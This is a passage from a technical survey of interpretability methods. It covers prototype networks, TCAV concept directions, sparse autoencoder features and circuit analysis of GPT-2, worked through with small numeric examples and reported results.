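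A reader can't tell from a pair of crops which shared property produced the score. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds an explanation of the prototypes themselves. Xu-Darme and colleagues describe one way to do this, which is to alter an image's hue, shape, texture, saturation or contrast and record how each similarity score changes. This still explains the similarity unit with its encoder, but in terms of visual properties instead of training patches. It could have exposed the JPEG problem if compression had been one of the properties altered.

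### Finding the prototype in the photograph

ProtoPNet's crops and enlarged Grad-CAM maps both depend on the assumption that each position in the grid corresponds to the matching square of the photograph. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) replaces the enlargement with Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that starts from one prototype.

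1. Take the prototype's similarity score and assign all of it to the position where the maximum occurred.
2. Divide it among the channels at that position in proportion to 1 / (dₖ + ε), where dₖ is the squared difference between the patch vector and the prototype in channel k. The channels that match best receive the most.
3. Pass these amounts back through the encoder to the pixels.

PRP doesn't use the class weights, so it explains the similarity unit with its encoder. In the small network, the latent vector (1, 3) and the prototype (1, 2) match exactly in their first number, so PRP assigns nearly all of the 0.693 similarity to h1. The gradient of the same similarity is 0 for h1 and −1 for h2, because h1 is already a perfect match and raising h2 would widen the gap. Both methods explain the same unit, but PRP shows which latent values make the similarity high, while the gradient shows how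 changing those values would affect it.

Gautam and colleagues tested the displays on traffic signs. They added a yellow square to every stop sign in the training set and trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class. It recognised all the stop signs with a square but only 6.5% of those without one. In the standard display, two of the ten stop-sign prototypes seemed to cover part of the square.

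| Change to the network | Accuracy on stop signs with the square | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.5% |
| Two suspect prototypes removed | 21.6% | 38.2% |
| Class weights then retrained | 88.8% | 38.2% |

In the network as first trained, the two prototypes in the second row were responsible, since removing them changed most of its answers. But retraining only the class weights brought most of the accuracy back, so the other prototypes must also have carried information about the square. Removing a component shows what the present network relies on but doesn't show where else the same information is stored, and anyone who wants to remove a shortcut needs to know both.

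When only half of the training signs had a square, the standard display pointed to two other prototypes, and removing them left accuracy on signs with the square at 100%. PRP maps showed all ten prototypes responding to the square, some weakly.

These maps are weaker evidence than the retraining. In most of the encoder, PRP uses the z⁺ rule, which Sixt and colleagues proved can make maps insensitive to their starting point. Two prototypes with their maximum at the same position could therefore get similar maps even if their vectors differ. The maps that Gautam and colleagues show vary between prototypes, so they have not converged completely. Replacing the prototype vector with a random one while keeping the position fixed would directly test whether the map depends on the vector.

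Xu-Darme and colleagues compared three displays: the enlarged map, PRP, and SmoothGrad multiplied by the input. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. They masked the pixels that each display ranked highest, up to 2% of the image, and recorded how much of the similarity score remained at the original position. The similarity score is a better measure here than the class probability, which also depends on every other prototype. The table shows the average share of the original score that remained for patches of test images, in networks with a ResNet-50 encoder. Lower values mean the masked pixels mattered more to the score.

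| Network and data | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad times input | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 71% | 66% | 60.5% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88% | 70.5% | 68% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 95% | 82% | 65% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 90.5% | 84% | 71% |

For ProtoTree on birds, masking the pixels that the standard display highlighted had almost no effect. The same display made the network appear to rely on the background, because in 51.9% of test patches less than 5% of the highlighted area fell on the bird. That share was 14.5% with SmoothGrad and 0.5% with PRP. For ProtoPNet, which used photographs cropped to the bird, PRP lowered the share only from 8.8% to 8.0%.

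The enlarged map thus hid a real shortcut in the traffic-sign network and suggested a false one in ProtoTree. The 0.5% figure still comes from a lenient test, because a patch passes with just 6% of its area on the bird. PRP and SmoothGrad also give different results, so the true share of background patches is uncertain, although the masking results favour PRP.

### What prototype metrics measure

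Huang and colleagues introduced two of the many scores for prototype quality, both of which Schlinge and colleagues discuss. The consistency score measures whether a prototype picks out the same part of the object in different images, and the stability score measures whether it still does so when the image changes slightly. Both scores assess the similarity unit and its encoder through a display method, so a poor score can come from the display rather than the network.

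Schlinge and colleagues adapted the consistency score in an evaluation with 22 metrics. They draw a box around the region that PRP highlights for a prototype, count how often each annotated part of the bird falls inside it, and average the percentages. A box that covered the whole bird in every picture would score very well, so we have to interpret this score together with the size of the region.

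Their other metrics test different components.

| Measurement | Component |
|---|---|
| Change in a similarity score after noise, blur and colour shifts | similarity unit with the encoder |
| Movement of the highlighted region after adding noise outside it | the same, plus the display method |
| Cosine distance between prototypes | prototype vectors |
| Share of class weights close to zero | last layer |
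| Change in the logits after noise, blur and colour shifts | whole network |

The cosine distance between two prototypes can change even when their functions in the network don't. It depends on the angle between the two vectors, measured from the origin, but ProtoPNet uses only the distance between points. If we subtract 2 from every number in the latent space of the small network, the prototypes become (−1, 0) and (1, 1) and the latent vector becomes (−1, 1). The squared distances remain 1 and 4, so the predictions don't change, but the cosine distance between the prototypes rises from 0.05 to 1.71. A high cosine distance is therefore weak evidence that two ProtoPNet prototypes do different things.

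Schlinge and colleagues also counted how many prototypes respond to a single image. A prototype responds if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity. The results for bird photographs are averages over four training runs.

| Network | Prototypes in use | Responding to one image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 1,348 | 70.2% |
| ProtoPNet after pruning | 1,892 | 1,262 | 69.1% |
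| ProtoPool | 205 | 168 | 67.3% |
| PIPNet | 858 | 68 | 74.0% |

ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes. Chen and colleagues' pruning method removes prototypes that respond to patches from several classes, which usually show background. Schlinge and colleagues conclude from the drop in accuracy after pruning that the removed prototypes still played a significant role. The evidence is weak, because the drop is only about one percentage point and accuracy varied by more than that between runs.

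In the same networks, 99.3% of the class weights were close to zero, which leaves about 2,800 of the 400,000 weights, or 14 prototypes per species on average. The component responsible for a single logit is therefore fairly small, and the figure of 1,348 does not mean that 1,348 prototypes support the predicted species. (Schlinge and colleagues started the weights between prototypes and other classes at 0 instead of −0.5 because they could not otherwise reach this sparsity.) But the prediction depends on all 200 logits, which together involve most or all of the prototypes.

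### How many prototypes guarantee a prediction

A typical ProtoPNet explanation lists the prototypes with the highest similarity scores, often the top ten. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) ask whether such a list is enough to guarantee the prediction. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's latent representation such that every image for which they hold gets the same prediction. This is a test of sufficiency, in the sense used earlier, because we fix part of the latent representation and let the rest vary.

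Their example is a network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes.

| | Emperor beak | Emperor neck patch | Black back, white belly | Royal beak | Royal crest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Weight for emperor | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight for royal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The logits are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. An explanation that lists only the top prototype would be "royal penguin, because of the royal beak", which implies that no other similarity is above 8. But the same explanation would fit another image with similarities of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, whose logits would be 137 for emperor and 115 for royal.

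To check a list, we work out the worst case for the predicted class. The listed similarities keep their values. Each unlisted similarity can be anywhere from zero to the lowest listed value, so we set it to that maximum if it favours the rival class and to zero if it favours the predicted class. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the list is sufficient. With only the royal beak on the list, the worst case is 216 for emperor and 120 for royal, so the list fails. If we add the emperor neck patch, no unlisted similarity can exceed 3. The worst case is then 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so royal is certain to win. The neck patch counts against the prediction, but listing it completes the guarantee because it lowers the limit on the unlisted similarities.

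Soria and colleagues also developed methods that use the geometry of the latent space. By the triangle inequality, a patch vector close to one prototype can't be too close to another prototype that is far from the first. In the small network, the latent vector is at distance 1 from A's prototype, and the two prototypes are √5 ≈ 2.24 apart. The latent vector is therefore at least 1.24 from B's prototype, so its similarity to that prototype is at most about 0.503. The margin is then at least 1.5 × (0.693 − 0.503), or about 0.28, so the distance to A's prototype is enough to guarantee the answer A.

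For real networks, the lists are much longer. The table gives the average number of prototypes required for a guarantee when the method adds them in order of similarity.

| Data | All images | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Pets | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
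| Birds | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

The geometric methods list pairs of a prototype and a position, so the sizes of their explanations aren't directly comparable with counts of prototypes. On birds, the triangle method needed an average of 671 pairs for correct predictions, whereas fixing 217 prototypes at all 49 positions means fixing about 10,600 pairs. For wrong predictions, the triangle method needed all 98,000 pairs. Soria and colleagues suggest that a large explanation could serve as a warning that the model is uncertain.

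They conclude that nearly all the original ProtoPNet explanations are misleading, but the averages don't quite support this. For correctly classified cars the average is 12.3 prototypes, so ten may well have been enough for many of the images. The worst case can also combine similarities that no photograph would produce, so a shorter list might be enough in practice. But for birds the average is more than 20 times the usual ten, and neither objection is likely to explain so large a difference.

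The averages of 14 prototypes per logit and 217 per guarantee come from separately trained networks, but they are compatible because they measure different things. Explaining one species' logit takes only that species' few prototypes, while guaranteeing the prediction requires ruling out 199 other species. A list of ten prototypes can correctly explain why a sparrow's logit is high without showing that no other species could have scored higher.

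## Concept directions and learned features as components

A concept direction is not part of a network in the way a prototype is. Training stores a prototype's vector in the network, which uses it in every prediction. Researchers calculate a concept direction after training, often from pictures the network has never seen, and the network makes its predictions without it. The same is true of the thousands of directions that a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first, can extract from one layer. Researchers have hoped that these directions are a network's basic units, which would require them to be components of the network and to have no smaller parts.

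### How TCAV tests a concept

The TCAV score of Kim and colleagues is the share of zebra pictures for which the "zebra" logit rises along the concept vector v for "striped", the normal to a linear classifier's boundary. To calculate it, we cut the network at the chosen layer. The part below the cut turns a picture into activations a, and the part above turns a into the logit y. With v scaled to length 1, the directional derivative

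S = ∇y(a) · v

is the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move in the direction of v. A picture counts towards the score if its S is positive.

Two sets of random pictures would also produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5.

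We can work out S by hand at the hidden layer of the small network. The logit of A is 2h1 + h2, so its gradient there is (2, 1). The logit of B has gradient (−1, 1), and the margin has gradient (3, 0).

| Direction | Derivative of A's logit | Derivative of B's logit | Derivative of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 3) | 1 | 4 | −3 |

(Scaling the third direction to length 1 would shrink its numbers but not change their signs.) The logit of A rises in all three directions, so each gets a TCAV score of 1 for class A. But moving along (0, 1) leaves the probability of A unchanged, and moving along (−1, 3) lowers it. A high score therefore means that the concept raises the class's logit, which doesn't necessarily make the class more likely. If the question is about the prediction, y should be a margin.

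The gradient in this example is the same for every input, so the scores can only be 0 or 1 and don't depend on how the zebra pictures differ. The same happens in any network if we split it where only linear steps remain before the logits.

### Whether the direction is part of the network

The target of a TCAV score is the class's logit, which the layers above the cut compute. The direction is only one term in the explanation.

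The layers below the cut also matter, because they produce the activations used to fit the vector. Suppose the pictures of a concept differ from random ones only in h1, which gives the vector (1, 0). If we swap the incoming weights of h1 and h2, the same pictures differ only in h2. The derivative of A's logit is still 2 along the old vector, but it is 1 along a newly fitted vector, (0, 1). Anyone who runs a randomisation test of TCAV therefore has to specify whether they refit the vector. Refitting suits a claim about stripes in photographs, while keeping the old vector suits a claim about a direction in the layer.

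We could add a node to the network that computes v · a and call it a "stripe detector", but no other node would receive its output. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), a survey of concept explanations, reports the same objection to probing, a related method that trains a classifier on a layer's activations. The classifier may pick up a correlation that the network never uses. The survey also describes concept bottleneck models, in which training assigns each concept, such as wing colour, to its own node. The network calculates its answer from those nodes, so each one is a component in the full sense.

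A non-zero derivative is too weak a test of whether a concept direction is part of the network's behaviour, because the derivative is zero only for directions at exactly right angles to the gradient. In a layer with thousands of nodes, almost any random vector would pass this test. A TCAV result is therefore meaningful only in comparison with results for random pictures. Even then, the component responsible is the part of the network above the cut, not the vector.

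### Layers, entangled concepts and positions

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examined how much a concept vector depends on the choice of layer and pictures. They used ImageNet photographs and Elements, a synthetic data set whose images contain shapes with controlled colours, textures and positions.

They call two vectors in different layers consistent if adding one to the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding the other to the later layer. They prove that this is possible only if the function between the layers is linear, apart from a periodic part that repeats exactly along the first vector. A trained network is very unlikely to meet this condition. In the small network, adding (1, 0) to the input (2, 1) changes the hidden activations by (1, 1). Adding it to the input (1, 2) changes them by (0, 1), because h1 stays at zero. No single hidden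 direction matches both changes. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) makes a similar objection to the view that directions are a network's basic units, because scaling activations can switch later neurons on or off.

TCAV scores can contradict each other between layers. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although classifiers could detect crosses with over 93% accuracy at every layer. Nicolson and colleagues measured this with an agreement score that is 1 when all layers agree on the sign of a concept's influence and 0 when they split evenly. It averaged 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 on ImageNet, but 23% of the Elements agreement scores and 14% of the ImageNet ones were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Nicolson and colleagues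 suggest that vectors from different layers capture different aspects of a concept. If so, the conflicting TCAV scores may all be correct, but none describes the sensitivity of the network as a whole to crosses.

Concepts that occur together produce similar vectors. In one version of Elements, every red shape was a triangle. A network trained on it to recognise striped triangles got a high TCAV score for "red" as well as for "striped" and "triangle", although colour wasn't part of the class definition. Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the network relied on red, because it classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly. This shows that the network didn't need red, but it could still have used red as extra evidence for a triangle, which would have been valid in this data. The high TCAV score for "red" could mean that the network uses colour or that the concept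 vector mixes colour with shape.

A concept vector can also encode position. When the example pictures had stripes only on the left, the vector represented "stripes on the left", and its entries for the right side of the layer were near zero. Nicolson and colleagues recommend plotting the size of these entries at each position, fitting vectors at several layers, and checking that related concepts are as similar as expected.

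A concept vector also depends on the pictures that the concept's examples are contrasted with. For a melanoma classifier, vectors for clinical concepts such as irregular streaks separated their examples from random pictures with an accuracy of only 50–65%, where 50% is chance. A vector near the low end of that range hardly represents the concept it is named after. Replacing the random pictures with images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised the accuracy to 60–75%.

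### Directions that read and directions that write

A classifier can separate a concept's examples perfectly and still give TCAV the wrong vector. For example, a concept might add (0, 1) to the small network's hidden activations, while something unrelated, such as background brightness, moves them along (1, 2).

| | Hidden activations | Logit of A | Logit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark background, no concept | (1, 2) | 4 | 1 |
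| Bright background, no concept | (2, 4) | 8 | 2 |
| Dark background, concept | (1, 3) | 5 | 2 |
| Bright background, concept | (2, 5) | 9 | 3 |

Adding the concept raises both logits by 1 and doesn't change the margin. But the linear classifier with the widest gap between the two groups has a normal along (−2, 1), because it has to ignore brightness. Along this vector, the derivative is −3 for the logit of A and −6 for the margin, so TCAV would score the concept as counting against A. The average activation with the concept minus the average without it gives (0, 1), the correct direction.

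Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) define the two kinds of vector in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*. If a concept is present to degree α, the layer's activations contain α times the concept's *encoding* direction s. The dot product of the activations with the *decoding* direction w returns α. In the example, s is (0, 1) and w is (−2, 1). The two directions coincide only in special cases, such as when nothing else in the layer overlaps with the concept.

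Descriptive claims about what a layer contains require the reading direction, while causal claims about what would happen if the concept were stronger require the writing direction. Doumanoglou and colleagues point out that many methods use a reading direction where a writing direction would fit better. Their method learns both directions together, without labelled examples of the concept.

The mismatch matters in real networks. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a printed timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin cancer data set. They compared the classifier's normal with the difference of averages at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16. The normal separated pictures with and without the concept better, but the difference of averages was closer to the true direction. The comparison somewhat favours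 the difference of averages, because the "true" direction was defined as the change in activations when the concept was added to a picture.

A practical test is to retrain a network to stop responding to the timestamp's direction. In VGG16, the timestamp received 62% of the relevance in a layer-wise relevance propagation map before retraining. Retraining with classifier normals lowered this only to 54–60%, while retraining with the difference of averages lowered it to 26%. In two other networks, the results of the two methods differed by at most three percentage points. In one of them, ResNet18, accuracy on pictures without timestamps also fell from 0.84 to 0.76, so suppressing the more accurate direction can remove useful information. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), which combines concepts with saliency maps, also uses the difference of averages.

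### Neurons or directions

If concepts correspond to directions, single neurons may have no special importance. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, using networks trained on handwritten digits and on ImageNet. They compared the pictures that most strongly activated a single unit with the pictures whose activations extended furthest in a random direction. In both cases, the pictures seemed to share a theme, such as digits with a round upper stroke. They concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of activations, not in individual units.

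Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) reached a different conclusion in *Network Dissection*. They studied the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, here trained to recognise places. For each unit, they compared the image regions that activated it with regions that people had labelled as objects, parts, textures, materials, colours or scenes. They counted the distinct concepts that matched at least one unit, then applied a random rotation to the layer's output and counted again. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the work, reports a significant drop for both networks it tested.

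The count of units that match a labelled concept is better evidence than the sets of top pictures. People find patterns easily, and a direction's top pictures can share a theme even if the direction misses most other examples of it. The count still depends on the list of concepts, since a unit that detects something nobody labelled is counted as a failure. But missing labels should affect rotated and unrotated units alike, so they can't easily explain why the count is lower for rotated units.

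This settles which axes are easier to name, not which are responsible for the output. Bau and colleagues note that the rest of the network can undo the rotation before continuing, so every prediction stays the same. We can do this in the small network by replacing h1 and h2 with r1 = h1 + h2 and r2 = h2 − h1, which rotates the layer by an eighth of a turn and stretches it. For the input (2, 1), r1 is 4 and r2 is 2. The logits become

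A = 1.5r1 − 0.5r2 and B = r2,

which are still 5 and 2. The margin is 1.5r1 − 1.5r2, so both nodes now affect it, whereas in the original only h1 did. The smallest set of hidden nodes responsible for the margin has grown from one to two, although the network computes the same function. The direction that was (1, 0) still accounts for the whole margin, but it no longer lines up with a node.

Lee and colleagues call the neuron the smallest entity in a network that can represent a concept, but they also report evidence that combinations of filters represent concepts better. Both statements can be true if "smallest" refers to the parts the network was built from. One advantage of neurons over arbitrary directions is that the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating a layer before its ReLU would change what the network computes. How useful single units are also depends on training. *Understanding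 the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) acknowledges that its method works only because interpretable units emerge during training.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than the layer has neurons, so the features have to share them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate these features without being given a list of concepts. Its encoder computes a list of numbers called latents from the layer's activations, usually far more numbers than the layer has nodes:

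fᵢ = σ(rᵢ · a + bᵢ),

where σ sets most of them to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions, plus a constant vector d:

â = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + d.

Training minimises the squared difference between a and â, often with a penalty for using many latents at once. Each latent has a read vector rᵢ and a write vector wᵢ, and the directions wᵢ form the SAE's dictionary. The user chooses the size of the dictionary, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that this number is separate from the unknown number of features in the network.

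Like a concept vector, a latent is not part of the network under study. We can insert the SAE by passing on â instead of a, but this slightly changes the network. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model. The table shows three of them. The last column compares inserting the SAE with setting the layer to zero, and 100% would mean that inserting the SAE does not worsen the model's predictions.

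| Dictionary size | Latents active at once | Squared error | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

### Whether learned features are the smallest units

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find *canonical* units, which would be unique, complete and indivisible. They tested completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They classed a latent as novel if its writing direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller GPT-2 SAE. Adding novel latents generally improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Adding the others generally made it worse because they duplicated existing latents, but replacing those existing latents with them helped. The 1,536-latent SAE had 657 novel latents compared with the 768-latent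 SAE. One responded to "make sure", and the smaller SAE made larger errors on text where that latent was active.

A larger dictionary is more complete, but its latents may be less elementary. If each image contains one of three shapes in one of three colours, a dictionary of six latents, one for each shape and one for each colour, needs two active latents per image. A dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a single latent for "blue square", even though "blue" and "square" are the simpler units.

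To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 writing directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The latent for "Einstein" broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check whether such breakdowns made sense, they gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the right latent from five. It succeeded for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing.

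There is strong evidence that small dictionaries miss information, but weaker evidence that features in large dictionaries are combinations, because the meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the directions. The rest could be noise or information specific to a feature, such as what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Even if we can write a vector as a sum, the network may not process its parts separately. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They argue that training ever larger SAEs is unlikely to find canonical units, though they don't rule out that such units exist, and they recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

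Research from 2026 has examined uniqueness more closely, often by training the same SAE from different random starting points. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, interprets an average cosine similarity of about 0.35 between matched latents as a sign that the decompositions are different but equally valid. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found better agreement in a small language model, Pythia-160M, but the figures depended on the measure. With about 32 active latents, the design with the most accurate reconstruction had the lowest score of five designs on one measure of agreement (0.51) but one of the better scores on another (0.84).

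Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) explain part of the disagreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Features that reappeared in independently trained SAEs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features had little effect individually, but they were concentrated in subspaces that did reappear. For the unstable features, the reproducible component is therefore the subspace, and the individual directions inside it depend largely on how the SAE happened to divide it.

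*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes the best case for unique features. It proves that if a sparse dictionary generated the activations, and the features vary richly enough, then any sufficiently efficient dictionary must be that same dictionary. The shapes and colours show why variation matters. One "blue square" latent can replace separate "blue" and "square" latents only if the two features always occur in the same proportion, because a single direction can't reproduce mixtures whose proportions vary. The theorem doesn't directly conflict with the results of Leask and colleagues, because it concerns dictionaries close to the right size and sparsity, which we don't know for a real network. It also can't help with features that never vary separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs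 activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

A dictionary can also make a component look smaller than it is. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), it takes two latents, with values 1 and 3, to represent the small network's activations (1, 3). These latents contribute 2 and 3 points to the logit of A. If we add the direction (1, 3) to the dictionary, one latent with a value of 1 can represent the same activations and contribute all 5 points. The smallest set of latents responsible for the logit shrinks from two to one, but the network hasn't changed, and the new latent combines both hidden nodes.

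A feature can therefore be the smallest responsible component only relative to a particular dictionary. Anyone who claims that "the Einstein latent is the smallest component necessary for this answer" should name the layer, the SAE and its dictionary size, and report whether the feature reappears when the SAE is retrained. They should also ablate the latent in the language model itself, because the meta-SAE only shows how one direction can be written as a sum of others.

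## When several smallest components fit equally well

Several components of one network can each qualify as the smallest responsible one, even when we fix the output, the elements and the criterion. The simplest example is a node that fires when either of two others does.

### AND gates and OR gates

Let u and v be hidden nodes that each output 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if u + v is at least 2, and an OR gate outputs 1 if u + v is at least 1. When both nodes are at 1, ablating either one by setting it to 0 changes the AND gate's output to 0, while the OR gate's output stays at 1 unless both are ablated.

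| Change | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| u set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| v set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both set to 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AND gate needs both nodes, so its smallest sufficient component is the pair. In the OR gate, either node is sufficient alone, so u and v tie for smallest. Someone who ablates one node at a time in the OR gate will conclude that neither matters. A search that keeps deleting nodes as long as the output stays the same will keep whichever node it tests last.

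The alternatives can also differ in size. Suppose the output is 1 when u is 1 or when v and w are both 1. The smallest sufficient component is u, but the pair v and w is also minimal because neither is sufficient alone.

A *blocking set* is a group of elements from which every faithful part of the network must include at least one. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest faithful part is the smallest set that contains at least one member of every blocking set. In the last example, the smallest blocking sets are {u, v} and {u, w}. Since u belongs to both, u alone is the smallest faithful part. The proof assumes that adding elements to a faithful part never makes it unfaithful, which holds for AND and OR gates but not for every network.

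### Degree of responsibility

If a cause is something whose removal changes the outcome, neither node causes the OR gate's output. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by allowing other changes first. They define a part's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes we have to make before the outcome depends on that part. If no such changes exist, the degree is 0. (The full definition also restricts which changes count.)

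Their main example is a vote among 11 people. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, any one supporter could have reversed the result by switching, so k is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. If the vote is 11–0, five other supporters have to switch before one more switch can reverse the result, so k is 5 and each supporter's degree is 1/6.

In the OR gate with both nodes on, we have to turn v off before u becomes decisive, so each node has degree 1/2. If the OR gate had ten active inputs, each would have degree 1/10. In the AND gate with both nodes on, each has degree 1. These values change with the input. If both nodes are off, each has degree 1/2 for the AND gate's output of 0 and degree 1 for the OR gate's. In the small network from earlier, h1 has degree 1 for A's lead over B, and h2 has degree 0 because it never affects that lead.

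These degrees show how much backup a part has. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), they match, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility. They aren't shares of a total, since they add up to 6 in the 6–5 vote and to 11/6 in the 11–0 vote, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns against reading them as probabilities. They also don't favour the smallest component. In the example with u, v and w all on, each node has degree 1/2, although u does alone what v and w can only do together.

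Chockler and Halpern also discuss a case where one cause pre-empts another. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If we record only who threw and whether the bottle broke, we have an OR gate, and each thrower has degree of responsibility 1/2. If we also record whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy still has degree 1/2 but Billy has 0. A neural network can also contain two components that both do a job, or one that does it and a spare that would take over if the first were removed. To tell these cases apart, we have to look at what the components output before any ablation.

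### A language circuit with spare parts

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found backup components in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They gave it sentences that stop just before a name. One says that Mary and John went to a store and stops after "John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They wanted to explain the margin, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56 over many such sentences.

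Wang and colleagues tested attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. Among the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, they identified a circuit of 26 that finds the names, suppresses the repeated one and outputs the other. Three "Name Mover Heads" do most of the last step. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average output over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names, because setting heads to zero gave noisy results.

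They tested the circuit in three ways:

- Faithfulness: with everything outside the circuit removed, the margin should stay about the same. The circuit kept 87% of it.
- Completeness: removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should have similar effects. This held for random choices of heads and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst cases found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original margin.
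- Minimality: for every head, there should be some group of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. Every head passed, though some changed the margin by only about 1% of its original value.

Wang and colleagues' minimality test differs from subset-minimality. They give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and combines their results with an OR. An explanation that meets both their completeness and minimality tests includes both circuits, while a subset-minimal explanation includes only one. Like the degree of responsibility, their minimality test counts a part if it becomes decisive after other changes.

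Removing all three Name Mover Heads lowered the margin by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads with the largest effect after the removal and named them "Backup Name Mover Heads". Four of them had already behaved much like Name Movers before the removal. The other four had done something else, such as copying both names equally. The group therefore seems to include both working duplicates and spares that took over only after the removal. Wang and colleagues suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

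A smaller circuit that leaves out the backup heads and some heads that work against the correct answer came within 0.1 of the model's margin, while the full circuit missed it by 0.46. The smaller circuit is therefore the better explanation by size and faithfulness, but it did worse on most of the completeness tests because it lacks the backup heads. It is a reasonable account of how the intact model produces "Mary", but a poor one of what happens when someone removes a head.

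*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found three kinds of logic gates in the circuit for this task: AND, OR and "ADDER". The inputs to an AND gate almost always came from heads with different functions, as we would expect if the gate combines different kinds of information. OR gates usually connected functions in nearby layers.

### How many explanations one network allows

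In Hadad and colleagues' example with six nodes and an output equal to q, 16 of the 64 possible subsets of nodes are faithful. Five of these are subset-minimal: v1 alone, and the four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. No node belongs to all five. Adding a node can also make a faithful subset unfaithful, since v1 is faithful alone but not together with v2.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* did this kind of complete count for small networks trained on toy tasks. It compared two ways of finding an explanation. The first locates a circuit and then works out what it computes, and the second proposes an algorithm and then looks for a part of the network that carries it out. Neither gave a unique answer, because several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and a single circuit could have several interpretations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* adds that the number of valid explanations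 grows substantially with model size. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this non-uniqueness as one of the key unsolved problems in studying how networks work internally.

The same happens in trained language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, returned to the Mary and John task in GPT-2. They searched for a set of connections that could do the task with all others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and shared only 96. With either set alone, GPT-2 produced the right name every time.

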